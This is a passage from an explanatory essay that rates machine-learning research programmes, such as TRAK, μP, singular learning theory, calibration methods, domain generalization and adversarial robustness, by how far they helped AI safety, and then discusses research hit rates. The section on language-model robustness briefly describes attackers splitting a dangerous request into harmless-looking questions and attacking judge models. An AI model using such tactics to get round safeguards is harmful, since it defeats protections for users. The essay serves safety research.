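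They first linearize the trained network around its final parameters. The network then becomes a logistic regression, a simple classifier whose inputs are the gradients of the original network. Statisticians have long had a good formula for how a logistic regression changes when one example is left out. Because each gradient has as many entries as the network has parameters, Park and colleagues multiply it by a random matrix to get a much shorter list $\phi$, which roughly preserves the inner products between gradients. The score of training example $i$ for a test example $z$ is then

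$$\tau_i(z) = \phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the matrix of shortened gradients for all the training examples, and $p_i$ is the model's probability for the correct answer to example $i$. Suppose each gradient is shortened to a single number, which is 1 for the test example and 1 and 2 for the two training examples. If the model gives their correct answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, their scores are $\tfrac15\times1\times0.5=0.1$ and $\tfrac15\times2\times0.1=0.04$. The second example has the larger gradient but matters less, because the model already gives its correct answer a high probability.

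Finally, Park and colleagues average the result over several models and set small scores to zero. The matrix $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$ reduces the weight of directions that many training examples share. Bacha and George's method, which traced the misclassified sheep to pictures with red squares, compares the gradients directly, without this correction.

To test the scores, Park and colleagues trained new models on 100 random halves of the training set. They added up the scores of the examples in each half and checked how well these totals predicted the ranking of the new models' outputs. On CIFAR-10 photographs and a language task, TRAK predicted about as well as the retraining method and was 100 to 1,000 times faster. It also predicted much better than other fast methods.

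A later analysis, *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), finds that the linearization adds substantial error, but TRAK can still separate highly influential examples from unimportant ones. The leave-one-out formula adds almost no error. Shortening the gradients too far can prevent TRAK from finding the influential examples. The formal results cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes many large networks.

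A tool like this could help a developer find the training data behind a dangerous answer. But the tests measured how well TRAK predicts the effect of retraining and did not compare how well people find harmful examples with and without it, so they fall short of the third level of help. The infinite-width theory also deserves limited credit, because Park and colleagues note that the formula for a single model also follows from influence functions, an older statistical method, with a standard approximation to the loss curvature. The NTK literature gave them a reason to expect the linear approximation to work, but they could have reached the formula without it.

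### Scaling rules for wide networks

The most widely cited practical result of the theory is μP, the scaling under which infinitely wide networks still learn features. In μP, the step size is $\eta=\eta_0\cdot(\text{width})^c$. The theory gives the exponent $c$, and the developer finds $\eta_0$ by trial and error on a small network. If $c=-1$, a step size of 0.001 at width 256 becomes about 0.00006 at width 4,096.

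In experiments that Simon and colleagues reproduce, the best step size for language models fell as the models grew wider under the usual scaling, but stayed nearly the same under μP. They acknowledge that the theory only partly explains this success, because it concerns the limit of infinite width, while the widths of real models are much smaller than the sizes of their data sets. Later work suggests that the few properties determining the best settings stabilize quickly as width increases. Researchers have also extended the approach to networks with more layers.

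μP mainly makes training cheaper. A safety team that trains its own models would save money too, but so would everyone else, and a better step size does not reveal what a model has learned. It may even bring forward the systems that safety researchers are worried about. So a result can matter a great deal to machine learning without reaching any of the higher levels of help for safety.

### The 2026 dispute

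Simon and colleagues see results like μP as early parts of a larger theory they call learning mechanics. It would predict coarse averages over training, much as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Many theorists working on it share what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, that real networks are imperfect approximations to infinitely large ones. Finding a finite-size effect that improves learning in a way nothing else can would refute the hypothesis. Real networks are more accurate than the NTK limit, but that does not refute it, because networks in the μP limit still learn features.

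Simon and colleagues suggest that, besides clearer regulation, the theory could support mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks. Researchers in that field often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activity, or that a small part of the network performs a given task. A theory could establish when these assumptions hold and explain how the mechanisms form during training. Simon and colleagues also expect that people will need to oversee AI systems even if those systems take over much of the research, and that a theory people can understand would help.

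Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Quick Paper Review* that the field "has yielded little practical fruit". He thinks it has mainly produced more theory to explain facts people already knew. He counts μP as the notable exception, but adds that people can derive such rules by experiment or from toy models. Engineers had told him that such academic theories were not useful in practice for large language models. He also objects that learning mechanics does not aim to identify the algorithm inside a particular network, so it could not be used to audit one rigorously.

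Simon and colleagues partly concede this last point. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology, and they expect safety to need all three. On that view, the theory helps safety only if it first improves interpretability, yet in most of their examples interpretability researchers found a mechanism first and theorists explained it afterwards.

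A commenter on Chan's review defended the theory by drawing a different lesson from its failures. If such sophisticated work on the learning process cannot explain the best language models, the explanation probably lies in the data. For example, writing Ruby code is more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to calculate this from the loss functions of the three tasks, and a theory of data might provide one.

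Chan gave three answers. First, between 2016 and 2018 researchers had already begun to abandon the theory of the time, after networks turned out to fit random labels, so the failure of newer mathematics adds little. Second, much simpler work had achieved more. Chan said that techniques from toy models of superposition (the way networks represent more features than they have units) are in production use at one or more leading AI companies. Third, if one elaborate theory proved useless, he saw no reason to expect better from a theory of data. Since a rock learns nothing from any data set, how a system generalizes depends on the learner as well as the data.

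The commenter's inference would be stronger if theorists had a complete account of the learning process that still didn't explain how language models behave. They are far from having one. Simon and colleagues, who want both kinds of theory, admit for instance that although a model's test loss falls predictably with more data and computing power, nobody can reliably calculate the rate from the data and the architecture. Chan himself does not think the theory has failed badly enough to rule out the learning process as the explanation.

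Chan soon softened his verdict. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, he wrote that parts of the work on infinite width and depth were much more interesting than he had thought. In a comment on another post, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, he described himself as "(slightly) more positive", at least about mean-field theory, which describes wide networks whose features do change. Another commenter had argued that corrections to the NTK leave most of its poor generalization in place, whereas mean-field theory starts from a better-behaved limit. Chan found the ideas more promising than before but did not point to a new practical use.

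### Singular learning theory

*The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* argues that classical learning theory makes the wrong assumptions and pursues the wrong goals, and that a useful theory will probably build on singular learning theory. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models in which many parameter settings produce the same function, as in neural networks. Safety researchers later began using it, hoping to understand how a network's abilities and values form during training.

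Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, $\lambda$. Take all the parameter settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume they fill. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, this volume shrinks as

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

With one parameter and the loss $w^2$, the settings within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum lie between $-\sqrt\varepsilon$ and $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=\tfrac12$. For the flatter loss $w^4$, $\lambda=\tfrac14$. Making $\varepsilon$ 100 times smaller shrinks the volume of these settings by a factor of 10 in the first case but only about 3 in the second. An ordinary statistical model with $d$ parameters has $\lambda=d/2$, while a neural network with the same number of parameters can have a much smaller value. The coefficient therefore measures the effective number of parameters rather than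 the total.

Watanabe's results describe a Bayesian learner, which weights all parameter settings by how well they fit the data. With $n$ examples, it roughly prefers the region of settings with the lowest value of $nL+\lambda\ln n$, where $L$ is the lowest average loss in the region. Suppose a simple solution has $L=0.10$ and $\lambda=10$, while a complicated one has $L=0.09$ and $\lambda=50$. With 1,000 examples, the totals are about 169 and 435, so the learner prefers the simple solution. With 100,000 examples, they are about 10,115 and 9,576, so it prefers the complicated one. The switch is abrupt and happens at about 43,000 examples.

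Safety researchers look for similar transitions while a network trains, an approach called developmental interpretability. According to Simon and colleagues, it treats training as a series of transitions that depend on the shape of the loss. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated the learning coefficient throughout the training of a small language model and used it to divide training into stages. They matched several stages to changes inside the model, such as the appearance of components that continue a repeated sequence. If this worked on large models, developers might learn that something new had formed before any test revealed it.

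The Local Interaction Basis, a related method that looks for interpretable directions in a network's activity, has done less well on language models. Lin mentions it as an example of interpretability work motivated by singular learning theory. Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues, who developed it, found in 2024 that it improved on PCA for modular addition and a small image classifier, but brought no substantial improvement for language models.

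Critics also question how much the theory explains. Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, objected that favoring functions that fill a lot of parameter space helps only if those functions also describe the real world, and that the theory does not show why this holds for neural networks. Another problem is that gradient descent follows a single path through the parameters instead of weighing all of them as a Bayesian learner would. Watanabe's results about error on new data also rely on the i.i.d. assumption. The coin agent's developers could not have used a low learning coefficient to determine which of the two goals the agent had learned.

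Simon and colleagues think singular learning theory has the same goal as learning mechanics but uses different tools, and they would like the two communities to share methods. So far singular learning theory has reached the second level of help, because it has changed which measurements some safety researchers make. It would reach the third if, for example, a jump in the learning coefficient during training revealed a planted fault that ordinary monitoring of the loss and outputs had missed.

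## Did other hoped-for research do better?

People hoped four other research programmes would make models more reliable or easier to inspect. Adversarial robustness did best, mainly because it changed how researchers test models. Bayesian methods made models' confidence more trustworthy on data that differed from their training data, but a simple method not based on Bayesian theory did as well or better. Disentangled representations and domain generalization did badly in large comparisons.

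### Bayesian uncertainty

An image classifier usually reports a probability for each class, and the highest can be close to 1 even for an input far from anything in its training data. For this reason, Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, call it an error to treat that probability as the model's confidence, as people often do. A Bayesian neural network instead uses many settings of the weights that fit the data. Their predictions are similar on familiar inputs and tend to differ on unfamiliar ones, but the calculation usually takes too much computation for large networks.

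Gal and Ghahramani found a cheap approximation in dropout, a common training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. They proved that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a related statistical model. To estimate uncertainty, the user leaves dropout on after training and runs the same input $T$ times:

$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t, \qquad \text{spread} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat{y}_t-\bar{y})^2$$

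Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the output of run $t$. If five runs give "cat" probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.96 and 0.98, the prediction is fairly certain. If they give 0.99, 0.35, 0.80, 0.10 and 0.95, a single run might have looked certain, but the average is only 0.64 and the spread is large.

The method works on existing networks trained with dropout. Gal and Ghahramani suggested that a system could pass its uncertain cases to a person, for example when sorting letters or running a nuclear power plant. Amodei and colleagues asked for much the same thing a year later.

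Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether such estimates hold up when the data change, and cited Amodei and colleagues on why this matters for safety. They trained classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on copies with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. To measure calibration, they sorted the predictions into groups $B_s$ by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

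$$\text{ECE} = \sum_s \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_s)-\text{conf}(B_s)\big|$$

If a network is 90 percent confident about each of 100 images and gets 60 of them right, the calibration error for that group is 30 percentage points. The table gives the error in percentage points across the distorted data sets. The upper quartile is the level that the error reached or exceeded in a quarter of these data sets.

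| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Variational inference | 6.4 | 18.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling adjusts the network's probabilities to fit held-out data. Variational inference is a more direct Bayesian method that learns a range for each weight instead of a single value. It did best on handwritten digits, but Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on ImageNet. An ensemble averages several networks trained from different random starting points.

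Dropout cut the median error to about a quarter of the ordinary network's on CIFAR-10 and to less than half on ImageNet. But the ensemble did better in three of the four columns, and Ovadia and colleagues classify it as non-Bayesian. Most of its benefit came from the first five networks, though running five takes five times as much computation as running one. Every method became less reliable as the distortion increased, which is when people would most need the estimates.

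Inputs from unfamiliar classes were harder still. In one test, classifiers trained to distinguish ten classes of bacteria by their DNA were also given sequences from 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65 percent of the answers given with at least 90 percent confidence were right. A system that asked a person for help only when its confidence was below 90 percent would have missed all of those errors.

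Low calibration error is also not enough for safety. A weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but cannot warn anyone about a particular storm. The 2019 tests used classifiers with a fixed list of answers, so they are weak evidence about whether a current language model can detect a mistake in a long answer.

### Disentangled representations

Researchers on disentangled representations wanted a network to describe each image with a short list of numbers, each standing for one factor such as shape, size or position. A disentangled description of Dietterich's slides would have had one number for bubble size and another for the bug's shape. Someone could then have deleted the number for bubble size before training the classifier.

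Most methods used a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z$ and then tries to reconstruct the image from the list. One well-known version, the β-VAE, minimizes

$$\text{reconstruction error} + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $q(z\mid x)$ is the distribution of the numbers for that image, and $p(z)$ is a fixed distribution in which the numbers are independent. A larger $\beta$ pushes the numbers harder towards independence. Researchers hoped each number would then correspond to a single factor, without anyone labelling the factors.

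Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this cannot work in general. Suppose that bug shape $z_1$ and bubble size $z_2$ are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. We can mix them into two new numbers:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The new numbers are also independent and follow the same bell curves, and a network that undoes the mixing can produce the same slides from them. But a change in bubble size now alters both numbers. Nobody could tell the two descriptions apart by looking at unlabelled slides, however many there were. The theorem extends this to other distributions with independent factors. Dietterich's real slides would have posed an even harder problem, because bug type and bubble size were not independent.

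The theorem allows a method to succeed if its built-in assumptions suit the data. Locatello and colleagues therefore tested six popular methods on seven data sets of simple images, with six strengths of regularization (the penalty that encourages disentanglement) and 50 random starting points, for a total of more than 12,000 models.

The choice of method explained 37 percent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59 percent, and the rest came from the random starting point. A lucky run with bad settings could beat an unlucky run with good ones, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. When they chose settings on one data set and used them on another, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one only 59.3 percent of the time, even with the same measure.

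For most methods, stronger penalties made the numbers less correlated when researchers sampled them from $q(z\mid x)$. But people normally describe an image using the average of that distribution, and the averages generally became more correlated.

Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably help a second model learn from fewer examples, one of the main promised benefits. Locatello and colleagues did not test whether disentanglement made models easier to interpret or fairer, the benefits closest to safety. They also warned that their negative result on learning might not hold for methods that use labels. The follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a representation can count as disentangled by one measure but not by another.

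Safety researchers still want networks whose parts have recognizable meanings. Sparse autoencoders are used to look for such features inside a trained language model. They rely on the assumption that only a few features are active at once, which is the kind of assumption the theorem shows is necessary. This similarity does not show that disentanglement research led to sparse autoencoders. The theorem is also a reason to check their features by experiment.

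### Domain generalization

Methods for domain generalization train on data from several sources, called domains or environments, and try to keep only the patterns that hold in all of them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that learns to label photographs with green backgrounds as cows and those with sandy backgrounds as camels, and so fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose a green background indicates a cow 80 percent of the time in photographs from one country and 90 percent in photographs from another. The difference is a clue that the background is unreliable, but ordinary training mixes the photographs together and loses this clue.

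Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best possible one in every environment. The practical version trains a network $\Phi$ to minimize

$$\sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_{w}\,R^e(w\,\Phi)\big\rVert^2_{w=1}\Big]$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, and $w$ is a number that scales the network's output. The second term is large if rescaling the output would reduce the loss in that environment. A network that relied on green backgrounds would have a lower loss if it were more confident in the second country and less confident in the first, so it would be penalized. A network that relied on the animal's shape would avoid the penalty if shape is equally reliable in both countries.

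Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, expected this kind of research to lead to "fairer, safer, and more reliable machine learning systems". They had both helped develop IRM. They built DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image collections, to compare IRM with other methods. In one collection, a network might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons and then have to classify sketches. They trained 45,900 networks to compare eight special methods with ordinary training on the pooled data.

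Every method has settings that researchers must choose, which is difficult when the test domain is supposed to be unknown. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the unseen domains for three ways of choosing these settings.

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM | Best special method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
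| Each training domain held out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 |

No special method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four standard datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and more varied alterations of the training images, and they note that the same techniques might improve other methods.

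IRM beat ordinary training only in the last row, which is not a fair test because a developer would not have images from an unknown domain. Its lead there came from one artificial collection, in which the colour of a handwritten digit is a misleading clue to its label. IRM scored 70.2 percent on these digits and ordinary training 58.5. Averaged over the other six collections, ordinary training led by 70.7 to 69.0. When the researchers chose settings with held-out images from the training domains, IRM lost its advantage on the coloured digits, scoring 51.8 percent while ordinary training scored 52.0. When they held out each training domain in turn, IRM led by only 36.3 to 34.2, and both did worse than guessing between the two labels.

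Part of the problem is IRM's practical version. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) analyses a version of the coloured digits with only two clues. Shape disagrees with the label 10 percent of the time in both training environments, while colour disagrees 20 percent of the time in one and 25 percent in the other. Even in this simple case, the practical version can fail to pick out shape as the stable clue.

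Ordinary training did not solve the problem either. Models trained this way were right only 47.2 percent of the time on photographs of wild animals taken at new locations. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) later reported similar results. Average accuracy over five collections was 63.3 percent for ordinary training, 61.6 percent for IRM and 63.6 percent for the best of three other standard methods.

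Much of the later research studies models trained on very large and varied data, such as CLIP, which learned from images and captions from the web. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) finds that variety in the training domains is critical to generalization. It cites earlier evidence that CLIP's advantage over models trained on ImageNet largely depends on training on images other than natural photographs. But adding sketches of some objects to the training data does not always help a model recognize sketches of others.

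The old benchmarks are hard to interpret for a model trained on much of the web, because its training data probably included sketches. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) therefore tested CLIP on 33 data sets that differed from ImageNet to varying degrees. After further training on ImageNet, CLIP did worse on the less familiar ones. The paper also warns that forcing such a model to ignore differences between domains could make it forget useful features, and proposes making it more aware of those differences instead.

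For safety, all these methods have the same weakness, which is that they depend on variation in the training data. IRM could not have helped the coin agent, because the agent's training levels never varied the coin's position. When the levels did vary it, ordinary training largely fixed the fault.

### Adversarial robustness

Some changes to an image are too small for a person to notice but make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers usually study changes within a strict size limit. On CIFAR-10, the standard limit is 8/255, meaning no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered images, and robust accuracy is its accuracy under a strong standard set of attacks within the limit.

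A linear classifier shows why small changes to an image can matter. Suppose it adds up the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, scaled from 0 to 1, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and labels the image "cat" if the total is above zero. Changes within the limit of 8/255 per value can move the total by at most $3{,}072\times0.01\times8/255\approx0.96$. They can't change the label of an image with a total of 2, but they can if the total is 0.5. A certified defence provides this kind of proof for particular images. For deep networks, one such defence classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote.

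Adversarial training is the main defence without a proof. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described the problem as minimizing the worst loss within the limit $\epsilon$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image. In practice, the network trains on altered images alongside or instead of clean ones. Mądry and colleagues hoped for a concrete security guarantee and saw robustness to a well-defined class of attacks as a step towards fully resistant models. Taylor and colleagues had already looked to adversarial machine learning for ways to handle people who adapt their behaviour to get around a system.

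Accuracy under attack has improved a lot since then. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that attacks could often reduce a classifier that outperformed people to random guessing, which is 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 had reached 71 percent by early 2024. The best model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 75.28 percent accuracy under attack and 93.6 percent without an attack.

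Bunzel compared 186 robust models from a public leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table gives averages, in percent, for the models trained against the type of limit described above.

| Images and limit | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 96.1 |
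| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 91.0 |

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs, but the table overstates the loss because the best ordinary models often have better architectures. Where Bunzel could compare CIFAR-10 models with identical architectures, the average loss was 7.9 points instead of 12.

The 2024 scaling study predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 percent, even with unlimited high-quality training images. In a small test with people, the original label no longer fit roughly 10 percent of the altered images, so the remaining errors might reflect a flaw in the benchmark more than a weakness in the models. The study also concludes that larger models and more data will not be enough without more efficient training methods.

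### Did robustness carry over to language models?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the problem has become harder. The team, from Anthropic and ETH Zurich, includes researchers who broke many early defences for image classifiers. They point out that even the simple image problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. For language models, there is no agreed limit on what an attacker may write and no formal definition of a harmful answer. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, but that model can also make mistakes or be attacked.

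Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences under these conditions. Developers train language models against known attacks, a descendant of adversarial training, and add separate filters. Neither method gives a guarantee like the one for the linear classifier, and people still find some weaknesses that automated searches miss. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may resist typical attacks better, but think resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved.

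Rando and colleagues also consider several replies. The first is that language models might be easier to protect in one respect, because a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas an image classifier must still say "cat" when there is a cat. But an attacker can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions. The second is that combining several imperfect safeguards may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such systems protect users, but warn that their complexity and secrecy make them hard to test. The third is that researchers have moved from a toy problem to the real one, so slower progress should be expected.

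The programme's most useful result for safety may be its standard for testing defences. Many early evaluations were too weak, so researchers learned to distrust a defence until someone had tried to break it with attacks designed for it. Rando and colleagues apply the same standard to language models and note that early evaluations overestimated the robustness of some defences. Safety researchers can use this standard even if no defence for image classifiers works on text.

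### Rating the programmes

The table rates the programmes by the four levels of help: being cited in safety work (1), changing what safety researchers do (2), beating a simple baseline on a safety task (3), and being used in a decision about a deployed model (4). It also includes conformal prediction and singular learning theory. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence described so far.

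| Programme | Highest level clearly reached | Best case for a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 2, through gradient attribution inside language models | People using SHAP scores found one kind of fault more often than people who saw only predictions (3) |
| Generalization bounds | 1 | AISI is asking for new learning theory, though not for tighter bounds of the old kind (2) |
| Infinite-width theory | 2, through the empirical NTK and data tracing | TRAK might help people find harmful training data, but nobody has compared them with people working without it (3) |
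| Bayesian uncertainty | 1 | Dropout gave better-calibrated confidence than an ordinary network on distorted images (3) |
| Disentangled representations | At most 1 | Sparse autoencoders have a similar aim (2) |
| Domain generalization | 1 | None, since the special methods did not clearly beat ordinary training |
| Adversarial robustness | 2, through standards of testing and training against known attacks | Adversarially trained image classifiers resist attacks far better than ordinary ones (3) |
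| Conformal prediction | 1 | Its guarantees held on medical images, but without a comparison on a safety task (3) |
| Singular learning theory | 2 | None yet |

The rating for Bayesian uncertainty is the most debatable. Amodei and colleagues explicitly wanted models that recognize their own failures, so better calibration on changed data could count as success on a safety task. Dropout beat both the ordinary network and temperature scaling, which would put Bayesian uncertainty at the third level. But an ensemble is also a simple baseline, and dropout mostly lost to it.

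For adversarial robustness, the third level depends on whether resisting tiny changes to images is a safety task. It would be for a camera that somebody might try to fool, but a real attacker need not keep within the limit of 8/255 on changes to each pixel. Even the second level is debatable, because computer security experts were attacking their own systems long before this research began, and AI developers might have copied them without it.

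The second-level ratings for saliency maps and infinite-width theory depend on how much credit an idea deserves for later work derived from it. Saliency maps would drop to the first level if attribution patching were counted as a separate invention. If TRAK were credited to older statistics, the main support for infinite-width theory's rating would be Lin's experiments with the empirical NTK.

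## What hit rate do these cases imply?

A hit rate is the share of research programmes that help safety, by a stated standard and within a stated time. None of the seven hoped-for programmes, from saliency maps to adversarial robustness, clearly beat a simple baseline on a safety task. But people discuss these programmes together because they disappointed, so their results don't show that undirected research rarely helps. The group leaves out programmes that succeeded, just as a history of great inventions leaves out those that failed, and we can't calculate a hit rate without knowing how many were left out.

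### From seven cases to a rate

To see how much depends on the choice of cases, suppose that adversarial robustness was a hit and the other six programmes were failures. Suppose also that, before looking at them, we consider every hit rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, an assumption that statisticians call a uniform prior. If $k$ of $n$ programmes are hits, the probability of a hit rate $p$ is then proportional to $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$, and the average of the possible rates is

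$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

One hit in seven gives a mean estimate of $\tfrac29$, or 22 percent, for the hit rate, and a 95 percent chance that the rate is between about 3 and 53 percent. If a more optimistic author changed only the list, adding five programmes that she knew had paid off, six hits in twelve would give a mean of 50 percent and an interval of about 25 to 75 percent.

Both intervals allow for luck but not for selection, because the formula assumes that somebody drew the programmes at random. If hits and failures have different chances of getting onto the list, then

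$$\text{odds of a hit on the list} = \text{true odds of a hit} \times \frac{\text{chance that a hit gets listed}}{\text{chance that a failure gets listed}}$$

The list of seven has one hit and six failures, so the odds of success on it are 1 to 6. If failures were six times as likely as hits to be listed, the true odds are even and half of all programmes succeed. If hits were three times as likely as failures to be listed, the true odds are 1 to 18 and only about 5 percent succeed. We can't tell from the list which of these is closer to the truth.

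The seven programmes were also chosen from research that somebody had hoped would help safety. Nobody had such hopes for most machine learning research, and most of it probably never helps. Some of it may have helped unexpectedly, but a list of research that fell short of expectations leaves those cases out.

### Choices that change the count

Even with a fixed list of programmes, the hit rate depends heavily on what counts as helping. The table applies the same formula to the ratings of the seven programmes.

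| Standard | Hits out of 7 | Mean rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work cites the programme | 6 | 78 percent | 47 to 97 percent |
| It changed what safety researchers do | 3 | 44 percent | 16 to 76 percent |
| It beat a simple baseline on a safety task, counting every arguable case | 3 | 44 percent | 16 to 76 percent |
| The same, counting only adversarial robustness | 1 | 22 percent | 3 to 53 percent |
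| The same, counting only clear cases | 0 | 11 percent | 0.3 to 37 percent |

The hit rate also depends on whether we count programmes or papers. Suppose each of the seven programmes produced 1,000 papers, and the one that succeeded depended on 20 of its papers. The raw hit rate is then 14 percent by programme and 0.3 percent by paper. Counting papers also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Papers in the same programme share its assumptions and tend to fail together, so 7,000 papers may be little more informative than seven programmes.

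Whether research counts as a success can depend on the time limit. Attribution patching appeared ten years after the 2013 paper on saliency maps, so saliency research gets credit for it under a ten-year limit but not a five-year one. The 2018 paper on the neural tangent kernel has had only eight years, so it cannot yet be called a failure under a ten-year limit.

Credit for later applied work is hard to divide. The data-tracing method TRAK, for example, drew on both the theory of wide networks and older statistics. Giving each full credit counts one useful tool as two hits, while splitting the credit requires someone to choose the shares. A stricter rule would credit a programme only if the tool would have arrived much later without it, but whether it would have is usually a guess.

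### Tracing successes back to their origins

Researchers in other fields have tried to measure how often basic research pays off. Several of the best-known studies started from successes and worked backwards.

In *Project Hindsight* (1969), the US Department of Defense examined 20 weapons and other military systems, including missiles, torpedoes and a transport aircraft. Teams of scientists and engineers looked for technology that each system's predecessor had lacked, then traced it back to the work that had produced it. They identified 710 research events, each a new idea and the work that first tested it. They classed 91 percent of the events as technology and 9 percent as science. Two events, or 0.3 percent, came from undirected research.

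The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) reached the opposite conclusion. It traced five civilian innovations: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory) and matrix isolation (trapping molecules in solidified gas to study them). About 70 percent of the events it found were "nonmission" research, which had no practical goal. The study concluded that all five originated in such research.

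Much of the disagreement comes from how far back the teams looked. Project Hindsight counted only work done since the Second World War. In TRACES, nonmission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation, and its history of ferrites began with crystal chemistry in 1895. The teams also chose different kinds of innovation. Many of the systems in Project Hindsight were improvements on existing weapons, whereas TRACES chose major innovations, which are more likely to have depended on new science.

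Project Hindsight also gave every event the same weight, so the transistor counted the same as a minor improvement. Its final report warns that the study did not examine the role of basic science as a whole. It says that people who knew nothing of wave mechanics probably could not have invented the transistor just by looking for a smaller, sturdier amplifier. It also suggests that undirected research has its effect largely through what engineers learn at university, which a list of events does not capture.

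Medicine had a similar dispute. Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps (1976) identified the earlier articles that had been essential to ten major clinical advances. They classed 62 percent of those articles as basic research and reported that 41 percent had no clinical aim when the work was done. Smith (1987), in *Comroe and Dripps revisited*, called the study unscientific and asked for bigger and better ones. In 2010, the advocacy group Speaking of Research published a post supporting the original study.

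Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat the study for the intensive care of newborns. They concluded that the original, as reported, was "not repeatable, reliable or valid". They then asked experts to choose five important advances in the field and used publication databases to trace the research behind them. By this method, only 2 to 21 percent of the research was basic, after a lag of about 17 years. They warn against reading too much into these figures because the new method also had serious limitations. They also covered only one branch of medicine, so their result does not directly contradict a figure for ten advances across medicine as a whole.

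These percentages give the share of useful research that was basic, so none of them is a hit rate. A hit rate is the share of basic research that was useful, and to calculate it, researchers also have to count the projects that led nowhere. Suppose a government pays for 900 directed projects and 100 undirected ones, and 90 of the directed projects and 20 of the undirected ones turn out to be useful. Undirected research then has twice the hit rate, 20 percent compared with 10 percent, but accounts for only 18 percent of the useful projects.

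### Following promises forward

In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues searched six leading basic science journals from 1979 to 1983 and found 101 articles that clearly promised a new treatment or a new way of preventing disease. They then checked what had become of each promise by October 2002.

| Stage reached | Technologies out of 101 |
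|---|---|
| At least one published randomized trial | 27 |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 |
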